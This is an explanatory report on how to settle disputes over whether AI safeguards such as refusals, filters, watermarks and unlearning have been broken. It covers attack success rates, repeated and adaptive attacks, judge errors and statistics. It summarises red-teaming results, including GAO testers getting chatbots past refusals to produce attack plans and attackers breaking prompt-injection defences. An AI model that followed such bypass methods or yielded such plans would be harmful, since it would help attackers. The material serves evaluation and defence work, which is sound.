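# Settling disputes over whether an AI safeguard has been broken

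## What is being disputed when someone says a safeguard is broken?

An AI safeguard is a technical measure meant to stop people from misusing an AI system or disguising what it has produced. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, hide marks in generated text and images, and try to delete hazardous knowledge from models. Other researchers try to defeat these measures, and the two groups often publish figures that seem to contradict each other. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences for language models. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never worked. These disputes can also have commercial consequences. One took Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

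Test results for the same safeguard can conflict even when nobody has measured badly. "Broken" can mean at least four things, and any result depends on who attacked, exactly what they attacked, and who judged whether the attack succeeded.

### Four kinds of safeguard

The oldest research concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The safeguard is a hardened classifier, one trained or modified to label such inputs correctly. Failure is defined precisely in this research. The safeguard has failed on an input x if someone finds an altered version x′ that the classifier mislabels and that satisfies D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is a chosen measure of distance and ε is a small fixed limit. For images, the usual rule limits the change to any single pixel, for example to 8 steps on a scale of 255.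 Anyone with the model can check a claimed failure in seconds.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. These safeguards include refusal training, extra instructions wrapped around the user's prompt, and separate models that screen requests or answers. They fail when the model gives out content it should have withheld, but such failures are hard to define. Rando, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that "harmful" has no formal definition and that there is no equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change an input, since an attacker may type anything. Taken literally, a rule that counts every harmful output as a break would include cases where a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it.

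A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a generator places in text, images or audio so that a detector can recognise them. It fails if someone can remove the signal and still have usable content, or if the detector finds the signal in material the generator did not make.

Unlearning removes particular knowledge from a trained model. The original goal was to remove the influence of one training example so completely that nobody could distinguish the result from a model never trained on it. Developers now want to remove whole subjects, such as bioweapons, while keeping related knowledge of virology. Unlearning fails if an attacker can recover the knowledge, and that attacker may have the model's parameters and be able to retrain them. Rando and colleagues warn that a model's inability to produce a fact does not reliably prove that the fact is gone.

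### The terms of a test

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence, because a claim of robustness without one is either impossible to test or trivially false. For example, an attacker who is allowed to flip bits in the model's memory can defeat any classifier. An attack therefore counts as a break only if it stays within the stated limits. If a developer promises that a system will withstand alterations up to size 1.5 by one measure of distance, an attack that exceeds that limit but is small by another measure does not break the promise, though it may show something important about the system's usefulness.

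That rule works well for research papers, which usually state their limits, but less well for products. A company that calls its chatbot safe seldom says against whom, so its critics assume a determined expert while the company may have had an ordinary user in mind. A developer can also abuse the rule by defining the threat model so narrowly that it excludes every realistic attacker.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, or of attack goals that are met. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading because it sounds like the share of attacks that worked. Published figures generally give the share of goals met, and one goal may have taken hundreds of attempts. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Judges make mistakes, and some automated judges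 count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless.

Finally, an adaptive attack is one built with knowledge of the particular safeguard. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker starts once the defence is completely specified and is then restricted only by the threat model. If the developer later changes the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive. A fixed collection of known attacks is easy to run but provides little evidence about an opponent who reacts. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict their surroundings, likewise holds that in its field, testing a fixed attack on a fixed defence cannot support a claim of robustness against someone who knows the defence.

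### Four claims behind one word

Someone who calls a safeguard broken may mean that it can be bypassed (an existence claim), that attacks often work (a rate claim), that bypassing it takes little time, money or skill (a resource claim), or that a bypass lets the attacker do serious damage (a severity claim). A test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, illustrates the differences. In spring 2026, GAO staff tried to get attack plans out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that the prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals and suspended accounts. The testers bypassed these safeguards with common techniques, and each platform produced a feasible plan in under twelve hours.

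A single working attack is enough to refute "this cannot be bypassed", provided that the attack falls within the threat model and the judge correctly scored it as a success. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that observation can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. A developer therefore cannot disprove a general charge of insecurity. Herley makes this point in an IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*: "If I tell you something is insecure, you can't ever prove me wrong." A bare charge that some attack must exist deserves little weight for this reason, but one that names the attack and the version deserves more because the developer can test it.

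Researchers have built certified defences for classifiers where alterations to the input have a fixed limit. These defences come with a proof covering every alteration within that limit, but nobody has anything comparable for jailbreaks.

Existence claims about chatbots also rarely add new information. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) had already stated that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards. People usually want to know how often safeguards can be broken, how easily and with what result.

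The 2026 GAO test doesn't show how often the safeguards fail. The investigators ran the experiment once on each platform, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports, and four successes in four single runs are compatible with a wide range of underlying rates. A claim about rates needs a stated set of requests, a stated number of tries, and enough of both. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN ran a test of that sort in late 2025, with simulated users planning violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that, on average, the chatbots offered practical help in roughly 75% of responses. That average is a poor guide to any one product, since Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged violence 76% of the time. To refute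 such a figure, a developer has to repeat the protocol on the same version and get a different number, or show that the judge mislabelled the answers, rather than point to one refused request.

A low failure rate does not refute an existence claim either. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing even one failure. The tester will almost certainly report a rate of zero, but an attacker could still find a failure because attackers do not pick inputs at random.

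A demonstration can show that a given amount of effort is enough to bypass a safeguard, but not that less effort would fail. GAO's testers needed less than twelve hours, so twelve hours can be enough, at least for people with their experience and on those topics. Somebody else may find a quicker way. A developer who says that a bypass takes "at least" several weeks of expert work is again making a security claim, and a single attack that took less work would refute it. Many attack papers do not address the effort or resources required at all. Nasr and colleagues say they assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence holds and not how hard it is to break. Their 90% figure is therefore not evidence that the defences are easy to beat.

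The severity of a bypass depends on what the attacker gets from it. GAO checked the plans it got from chatbots through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, which is far more than most jailbreak studies do. It conceded that the information was not new, but the chatbots assembled a viable plan in hours, when the same work might otherwise take weeks or months. Capability gain is this improvement over what the attacker could do by other available means. A developer can admit that the bypass was real and still contest its severity by showing that the output is wrong or that a search engine would have served as well.

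### How 1% and 90% can both be right

A hypothetical chatbot has a safeguard against dangerous requests. Its developer sends it 1,000 such requests, once each. Ten get a harmful answer, and the developer reports an attack success rate of 1%.

A researcher takes 100 of the same requests and sends each one 230 times, word for word. The chatbot's answers vary at random, so a request that fails once may work later. The researcher counts a request as unblocked if any of its 230 answers is harmful. Suppose that every request has the same 1% chance on every try, independently of the others. The chance that all 230 tries fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 230 times, which is about 0.10. So about 90 of the 100 requests get through at least once:

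1 − (1 − 0.01)²³⁰ ≈ 0.90

The researcher reports 90% and the developer reports 1%, although both used the same version, requests and judge, and neither made a mistake. The developer's figure is the share of attempts that succeed, while the researcher's is the share of goals reached within 230 attempts. The developer's figure can also be calculated from the researcher's records, where about 230 of the 23,000 answers are harmful, or 1%.

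The developer's number applies only to someone who asks once and gives up, and the researcher's only to someone who keeps asking and is never locked out. If the service suspended accounts after twenty blocked requests, the second person would succeed on about 18% of the requests before losing the account, and would then have to open another.

The developer's 1% does not even settle what a patient attacker would achieve. Suppose instead that ten of the 1,000 requests work every time and the other 990 never do. The developer still measures 1%, but now repetition gains the researcher nothing, and the second figure comes out at about 1% too. One has to know how the failures are spread over the requests, which an average conceals. (The general conditions for comparing two rates are the subject of the next section.)

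Changing the attacker, rather than repeating the attack, can produce a nearly identical gap. Nasr and colleagues found this with two of their twelve defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which protect models against instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document or web page. The success rate was as low as 1% for standard attacks from a public benchmark, but above 95% for an automated search tuned to the defences. The two percentages alone don't show which kind of gap a reader is looking at, and the remedies differ. Limiting the number of tries might be enough in the invented case, while a defence that fails against a tailored attack may need a new design.

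### The facts to line up first

Before anyone argues about who is right, both sides should be able to fill in the same seven entries.

- Version: which model, on which date. Companies update hosted models without announcing it.
- Interface: the public app, the website, or the connection that programmers use. Safeguards can differ between them.
- Layers switched on: refusal training alone, or also the filters on requests and answers, the monitoring and the account suspensions.
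- Attacker knowledge: *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) ranks this from "white-box", meaning full access to the model and its defences, down to "no-box", meaning no knowledge and no direct access.
- Attempts allowed: per request and in total, and whether the reported rate counts attempts or goals.
- Request set: which forbidden requests, who chose them, and whether answering them would really do harm.
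- Judge: who or what decided, by which rule, and how often it errs.

A difference in any one of these can produce the whole disagreement. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, states that success rates cannot be directly compared when the threat model or the attacker's objective differs. Papers often leave these details out. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the jailbreak literature and found that papers frequently define their success rates ambiguously and that the released code often omits the calculation. Unless the testers kept detailed logs, the only remedy is to run the experiment again.

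### What each side stands to gain, and what it knows

Low attack success rates help developers sell a product, justify releasing it and calm regulators, while high rates bring attack researchers publication, press coverage and, for security companies, customers. Cisco, which sells security products, tested major chatbots with requests about biological weapons and found none fully resistant, with attack success rates as high as 88%. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports the test under a headline that gives that peak figure.

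None of this requires bad faith. Carlini and colleagues describe how people who have spent months building a defence come to believe in it, especially once the first few attacks fail. They advise defenders to switch sides at that point and try as hard as they can to break their own work. An attacker who has finally got a harmful-looking answer has a similar reason not to examine it too closely. Nasr and colleagues guarded against this by checking every successful attack by hand, to make sure it had not merely exploited the scoring. Attackers and defenders also overlap, since several of the Nasr team work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build safeguards themselves.

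The two sides differ more in what they know than in what they want. The developer knows which version was running, which layers were active and what has changed since. The researcher knows the attack and how many ideas failed before it. Each has reasons to keep quiet, because a developer that documents its filters and a researcher who publishes a working method both help the next attacker. GAO withheld the details of its tests from the public for that reason and gave its findings to the companies on request. The companies replied that they have several layers of protection and that all of them had improved their safeguards since the spring. That may well be true, but it describes later versions and doesn't contradict what GAO found in the spring. Likewise, when a developer patches a reported attack, runs it again and sees it fail, that failure doesn't refute the original finding.

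## When can two failure rates be compared?

Readers usually compare two attack success rates to learn which system is safer or which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues ask what would justify either conclusion. A published rate describes the answers that one tester collected, but readers want to draw conclusions about requests that nobody has sent yet. They are therefore trying to compare the underlying probabilities that the two rates estimate.

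### What a rate estimates

In their account, the threat model determines this probability and has three parts. The success criterion defines which answers count as undesirable. The distribution of goals describes the harmful requests an attacker might make and how common each one is. The conditions cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints. A test only approximates the threat model, using a judge in place of the criterion and a finite list of requests in place of the distribution. The tester must also choose how to turn several attempts at one goal into a single verdict, and a different choice gives a different probability.

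Two failure rates can be compared when comparing the underlying probabilities makes sense, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and when each test measures its own probability accurately, which they call measurement validity. Without conceptual coherence, better measurement doesn't make the rates comparable.

They illustrate this with a hypothetical clinical trial. Doctors randomly assign patients to a new treatment or the standard one, and after three years 65% of those on the new treatment are alive, compared with 40% of the others. With enough patients, that is good evidence that the new treatment improves three-year survival. If the doctors had instead counted survivors of the new treatment after two years and survivors of the standard one after three, the comparison would be invalid, however many patients they recruited. Even a valid survival comparison doesn't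 establish that the new treatment is better overall, since it may have terrible side effects or cost too much. Similarly, an attack with a higher success rate can be the worse choice for an attacker if it takes a thousand times the computing power.

Failure rates are easier to compare in medicine in one respect, because three years means the same thing to every doctor. There is no natural number of attempts after which an attacker gives up, so testers have to choose one, and they choose different numbers.

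Two failure rates can be comparable even if they were measured with different procedures. To compare how much toxic speech a system produces in English and in French, a tester needs one definition of toxic speech but a different set of test questions for each language. Identical procedures can also produce a bad comparison. If a developer trains a new version of a system on a benchmark's questions, rerunning the benchmark no longer measures what it measured before.

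The list of requests can also make a comparison invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that other researchers had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of these requests got an answer that counted as a success without any jailbreak. But some of the requests don't clearly violate those policies. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly would not in two, and was borderline in seven. They also object to using such lists to rank the subjects on which a model is weakest, because nobody has checked that the requests about crime are as hard to get answered as the requests about adult content.

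### One attempt and the best of k

The hypothetical chatbot in the previous section failed on 1% of requests when its tester sent each one once, and on about 90% with 230 attempts each. The first figure is a one-attempt rate and the second a best-of-k rate, with k = 230. In general, a request that succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability

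1 − (1 − p)^k.

Chouldechova and colleagues found the two kinds of rate compared in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their new attack succeeded on 89% of requests against a Llama 2 model and a well-known rival attack on 31%. The new attack varied the settings that control randomness in the model's answers. It generated eight answers at each of 49 settings, making 392 attempts per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising answer. The rival attack refined its prompt over 500 steps and then got a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The new attack may still be better, but these two figures aren't enough to show it. A fairer test would have also given the rival 392 attempts, using prompts it produced during its 500 steps.

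As noted in the previous section, how much an attacker gains from repeating requests depends on how the failures are spread across them. Suppose two hypothetical systems are tested on the same 100 requests. In system X, every request gets past the safeguard 5% of the time. In system Y, five requests always get past it and the other 95 never do.

| Independent attempts per request | System X | System Y |
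|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 5% |

For a given average one-attempt rate, the best-of-k rate is highest when every request carries the same risk, as in X, and lowest when the risk is concentrated in requests that always succeed, as in Y. So if only the one-attempt rate is known, and it is 5%, the rate after 50 independent attempts could be anywhere from 5% to 92%. Extra attempts can also change which system looks safer. If every request to another system, Z, succeeds 1% of the time, Z's one-attempt rate is a fifth of Y's. But Z's rate passes Y's at the sixth attempt and reaches 39% at the fiftieth, while Y's stays at 5%.

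Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in real models when they reran the 2023 experiment on Llama 2 chat models. They used 100 harmful requests and the original 49 settings, but collected 49 answers to each request at each setting. For the larger, 13-billion-parameter model, the one-attempt rate stayed near 20% at almost every setting and changed only at the highest temperatures. (Temperature is the main control on how random the answers are.) The best-of-49 rate, however, climbed as the temperature rose. Many requests had become less likely to succeed, but others had gone from almost no chance to a small one, which is often enough over 49 attempts. In effect, raising the temperature made the model less like Y and more like X. The 7-billion-parameter model showed a clearer rise in the one-attempt rate too, so in some models the settings matter even with a single attempt.

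They also sent the 160 requests described above, unmodified, to the smaller model 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% against the same model with about 50 attempts, and many of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable either. A temperature of 2.0 is also far above ordinary use and can produce garbled text, which a judge may mistake for compliance. Still, a jailbreak that gets 50 attempts should succeed more often than sending the unmodified request 50 times, and few papers include that comparison.

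Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that a tester can avoid thousands of attempts by measuring a few and extrapolating, if the tester models how success probabilities vary between requests. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and modelled the variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on the attack, the model and the judge. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts leaves about 40% of the previously unbroken requests still unbroken. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share broken within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points.

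The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives the chance that a request works at least once in k attempts, but using each request's observed success rate as p gave estimates that were off by 12 percentage points on average. This is because a small test can miss requests that rarely work. A request that works once in 500 attempts will probably never work in a test of 100, so the tester records p as zero, yet it has about an 86% chance of working at least once in 1,000 attempts.

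Feng and colleagues also saw a ranking reverse. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a simple attack that makes random changes to the text did worse with one attempt than prompts from a specially trained attack model. By 15 attempts it had overtaken them, and at 1,000 it led by 93% to 75%. Their method has a weakness, because a Beta distribution gives no request a probability of exactly zero and the formula therefore implies that every request eventually breaks. That would be false of system Y, and a test with 100 attempts can't rule out requests that never break.

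### How procedure changes a ranking

In October 2026, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues examined several of these choices together in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and judged the results in three ways.

The researchers changed how many answers two attacks could get from Vicuna. DeepInception, which puts each request into a fixed template, originally got one answer per request and succeeded on 32% of requests. An attack that repeatedly rewords the request ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. When the researchers limited both attacks to five candidate answers per request, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewording fell to 16%, so rewording went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. They point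 out that the new limit also cut the rewording attack from five starting points to one. The number of answers may therefore explain only part of the reversal.

In another experiment they sent Llama 2 the 50 requests without any jailbreak, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. With a single answer per request, none of the 50 had succeeded under any of the three judging methods. With 100 answers per request, the share of requests that succeeded was 100% according to a check for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a language model with detailed scoring instructions. One researcher read the answers informally and estimated about 42%. Some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent.

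The choice of judge, discussed in the next section, had the largest effect. Attacks that translate requests into less common languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) according to the refusal-phrase check, but in 4 of 150 (2.7%) according to the language-model judge. This moved them from first among the eight attacks under the refusal-phrase check to last under the language-model judge.

The models are old and small. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the complete experiment, so they claim no statistical significance. The study is good evidence that changing the procedure can reverse a ranking, but we can't infer from it how many published rankings would reverse.

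Attacks can keep the same ranking even when a stricter definition of success changes their rates. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counted a jailbreak as successful only if an automated judge called it harmful ten times out of ten, instead of once. Rates fell by 12 to 24 points in all eleven combinations of attack, model and judge tested, but the attacks kept their order. The test set had only ten requests, so a single request was worth ten points. Even so, a reader may be able to trust the order of two attacks when neither percentage is right, provided the testers treated both alike. Feng and colleagues' reversal suggests caution in assuming that the order would hold with a different number of attempts.

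### When the attacker learns between attempts

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k assumes that attempts are independent, but a real attacker reads the refusal and tries something else. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) introduces a benchmark for attackers who adapt in this way.

It has 21 scenarios. In each, a language model does a job, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to customers, while an attacking model controls part of what it reads. The attacker wins if the defending model breaks a specified rule, for example by revealing a password. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees all earlier replies, but each round is like a new chat for the defender. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. There were five battles for every scenario and pairing, which made 945 in total, or 315 for each defender. The table shows the share of battles that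 the attacker had won by a given round.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Every row comes from the same battles, scored at a different cut-off, so only the number of rounds changes. A developer who stopped after one round would report near-perfect safety for all three models. Fifteen rounds is also an arbitrary cut-off, because the researchers chose it to save computing costs and the rates were still rising. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly different figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%, and the same 0 to 1% for the first round.

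In at least the three scenarios where Jain and colleagues checked, much of the increase came from attackers learning, not just from repetition. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers that also had 15 attempts but no memory of them won none of 36. Letting the defender remember earlier rounds, with the attacker's instructions unchanged, reduced the attacker's wins from 31 of 54 to 17 of 54. A description of a test as "fifteen rounds" is therefore incomplete unless the tester also states what each side remembers.

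The jump from the first round to the fifteenth is large partly because the researchers revised the scenarios during development so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds. A test built from requests that either work at once or never work would show a much smaller jump.

Failure rates also differ widely between scenarios, which the overall percentages don't show. Opus and GPT-5.4 have about the same overall rate, at 7.9% and 9.5%, but in the scenario where the model has to protect a previous user's password, attackers beat Opus in 9 of 15 battles and each of the other two models in 1 of 15. In a scenario with forged reviewer scores, Gemini lost 8 of 15 and the others lost none. The ranking therefore depends on the distribution of goals, and anyone who weighted the scenarios differently because their product handles passwords or conference submissions would get a different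 ranking from the same battles.

### How much of a difference is chance?

The counts of nine losses and one loss each come from only fifteen battles, so both loss rates are uncertain. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Jain and colleagues give a range of 36% to 80% for the 9 of 15, and 1% to 30% for the 1 of 15. They then ran 60 battles for each defender and got 30 losses for Opus, 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini, which confirmed the contrast. The difference between Opus and GPT-5.4 over all 21 scenarios, however, could easily be due to chance.

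The most common interval for an observed rate r in n independent trials is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated sets of 3 to 100 questions, where they knew the true rate. The intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the supposed 95% interval captured the truth only 92.5% of the time. If a test finds no successes at all, or nothing but successes, the interval shrinks to a single point and suggests complete certainty. They recommend Bayesian intervals or one that Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927:

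[r + z²/(2n) ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson's interval for small sets of yes-or-no results.

Wilson's interval runs from about 2% to 11% for 5 successes in 100 requests, and from about 6% to 17% for 10 in 100. A developer whose new filter cuts the rate from 10% to 5% on separate sets of 100 requests has therefore not shown that the filter works. The developer would need roughly 430 requests for each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. Using the same requests for both versions can reduce this number, because the developer can then see which requests changed from success to failure.

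Repeating requests doesn't increase the sample size when the question is how many requests of that kind a system would answer. Suppose a tester sends system Y its 100 requests 50 times each and gets 250 harmful answers out of 5,000. Treating those as 5,000 independent trials gives an interval of 4.4% to 5.6%, which is too narrow because the sample size is still 100. All the harmful answers come from the same five requests, and another 100 requests of the same kind might easily have included two or ten that always work. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for grouped data like this also fails when the sample is small.

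The reversal on Vicuna is probably not due to chance in which requests were selected. Under the original budgets, the Wilson intervals for Nguyen and colleagues' counts are 21–46% for DeepInception and 50–76% for rewording. Under the new budgets, they are 52–78% for DeepInception and 8–29% for rewording. The intervals don't overlap under either set of budgets, though a complete rerun with different random choices could still change the figures.

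A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. If Huang and colleagues had used 10,000 requests, the intervals around 89% and 31% would have been very narrow, but comparing the two figures would still have meant comparing 392 answers with one.

### Do standard benchmarks already solve the problem?

Researchers have complained about inconsistent testing for years, and public benchmarks are their main remedy. HarmBench and JailbreakBench provide shared requests, judges and test software. Even if everyone used them, failure rates might not be comparable.

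The best evidence for that view comes from *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that reads jailbreak papers and turns the attacks into working code for a common test framework. The system reproduced 30 attacks, eight of them from the text alone, under settings matched to the original papers. On average, the reproduced rates were only 0.26 points higher than the published ones. Individual rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 points on average, ranging from 16 points too low to 20 too high. The 0.26-point average slightly overstates the system's accuracy, because the system retried an attack when the result was more than ten points too low, but not when it was too high. Even so, the result counts against the suspicion that published jailbreak rates are mostly noise.

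But two rates can each be reproducible without being comparable. Huang and colleagues' 89% and 31% might both replicate perfectly under their own settings without making the comparison any better. Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks against ten models with the same requests and the same judge, which removes two large sources of confusion. But they ran each attack with the default settings from its own paper, so the number of attempts still varied between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues' rankings reversed even though they also used standard requests.

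Chouldechova and colleagues argue that standardising everything would still not be enough, because one judge can make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's. A fixed set-up also tests only one version of an attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, accept this as a valid threat model but found that other variants of the same attack reached requests that the best single version missed. (A later section deals with choosing among settings.)

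Standard benchmarks work well for narrower tasks, such as checking whether a new version of a model resists a fixed set of attacks better than the old one. The comparison is valid if both versions face the same number of attempts, the judge is about as accurate on both, and neither was trained on the requests. Disputes between developers and attack researchers seldom involve such a comparison. The developer's failure rate may come from ordinary requests to a live service, and the researcher's from a tailored attack with thousands of attempts. Running HarmBench would produce another failure rate without explaining why theirs differ.

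## Who decides that an attack succeeded?

The attacks that Nguyen and colleagues ran in less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to one judge and 2.7% according to another. Some answers neither refused the request nor gave the attacker anything useful, which helps to explain the gap. The researchers read the 50 final answers from Vicuna, one of the three models, and found that in 31 of them the model had translated the request back into English instead of answering it.

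### Five kinds of judge

The cheapest way to judge an attack is a keyword rule, which searches each answer for refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Anyone can rerun the rule and get the same results, but it counts gibberish and off-topic text as successes and misses harmful answers that happen to contain a listed phrase.

A language model can judge each answer against written instructions, but its verdicts depend on how those instructions are worded. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge model twelve versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had it score six models' answers to 400 requests. Depending on the wording, the judge called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, while GPT-4.1's share varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Verdicts on copyright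 requests varied most, by almost 40 points, compared with about 4 for chemical and biological requests. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which wording is right.

Giving an LLM judge a developer's own definition of harm may not settle the matter. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that their verdicts seldom changed when the definition differed from the standard of safety they already applied.

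Trained classifiers are models built only to judge whether an answer is harmful, and their accuracy depends on how closely the answers resemble their training data. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them on 100 human-labelled answers, 50 harmful and 50 harmless. The researchers then rewrote the answers as stories and, separately, added harmless text before and after the originals, changes that left the harmful answers harmful.

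| Classifier | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed | Missed when told as a story | Missed with harmless text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 22% | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 12% | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard was the most accurate on the original answers, but it missed every harmful answer when harmless text surrounded that answer. Each answer counts for two points here, so the small differences mean little.

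Judges can't be ranked from lenient to strict, because the order can change with the attack. For the translation attacks, Nguyen and colleagues' trained classifier counted 94 successes in 150, while their language-model judge counted 4. For DeepInception, which uses a fixed template, the classifier counted none in 150 and the language model counted 56.

Human raters handle changes of style better than automated judges do, but most can't tell whether a bomb design would work. Different raters may also be answering different questions. The raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. A specialist asked whether the same answer was dangerous might say no.

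The remaining option is to check whether the answer would work in practice, by running the code or, as GAO did with its attack plans, by investigating whether the plan is feasible. This provides the best evidence, but it is slow, and for many of the worst requests nobody can run the test safely or legally. A failed trial may only show that the tester lacked skill.

### How a 2% failure rate becomes 6.7%

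Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless answers it flags.

Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's answers to a set of dangerous requests are harmful, and that the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 20 are harmful, and the judge flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless answers. The tester reports 67 successful attacks, a rate of 6.7%, but nearly three-quarters of them are mistakes.

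In general,

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate).

This judge overstates any true rate below one third and understates any rate above it. If 60% of the answers were harmful, it would report 56%. The same judge can therefore overstate a developer's low figure and understate an attacker's high one.

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

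true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

Here the correction gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, which recovers the 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for language-model judges, with both error rates estimated from labelled answers.

The correction needs good estimates of those error rates, especially when harm is rare. If the false positive rate in the example were 4%, the true rate would be 3.1%, and if it were 6%, the true rate would be 0.8%. At 7% the formula gives a negative number. Estimating a false positive rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 labelled harmless answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the correction in a study of scientific peer review, set negative estimates to zero. It also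 widened its confidence intervals to account for uncertainty about the judge's error rates, which few jailbreak papers do.

The corrected estimate is less precise when the judge is weak. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), its variance grows with the inverse square of the gap between the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate, so halving the gap quadruples the variance. The paper also warns against using one set of error rates to correct the results of several models, because one model's answers may be harder to judge than another's.

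Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate that problem with two systems that both give harmful answers exactly half the time. A judge that classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly can still report a failure rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if it flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless answers from the first system, and 90% and 30% from the second. They also cite a real case in which a rule-based judge and GPT-4 both often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive harmless way of responding for compliance, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

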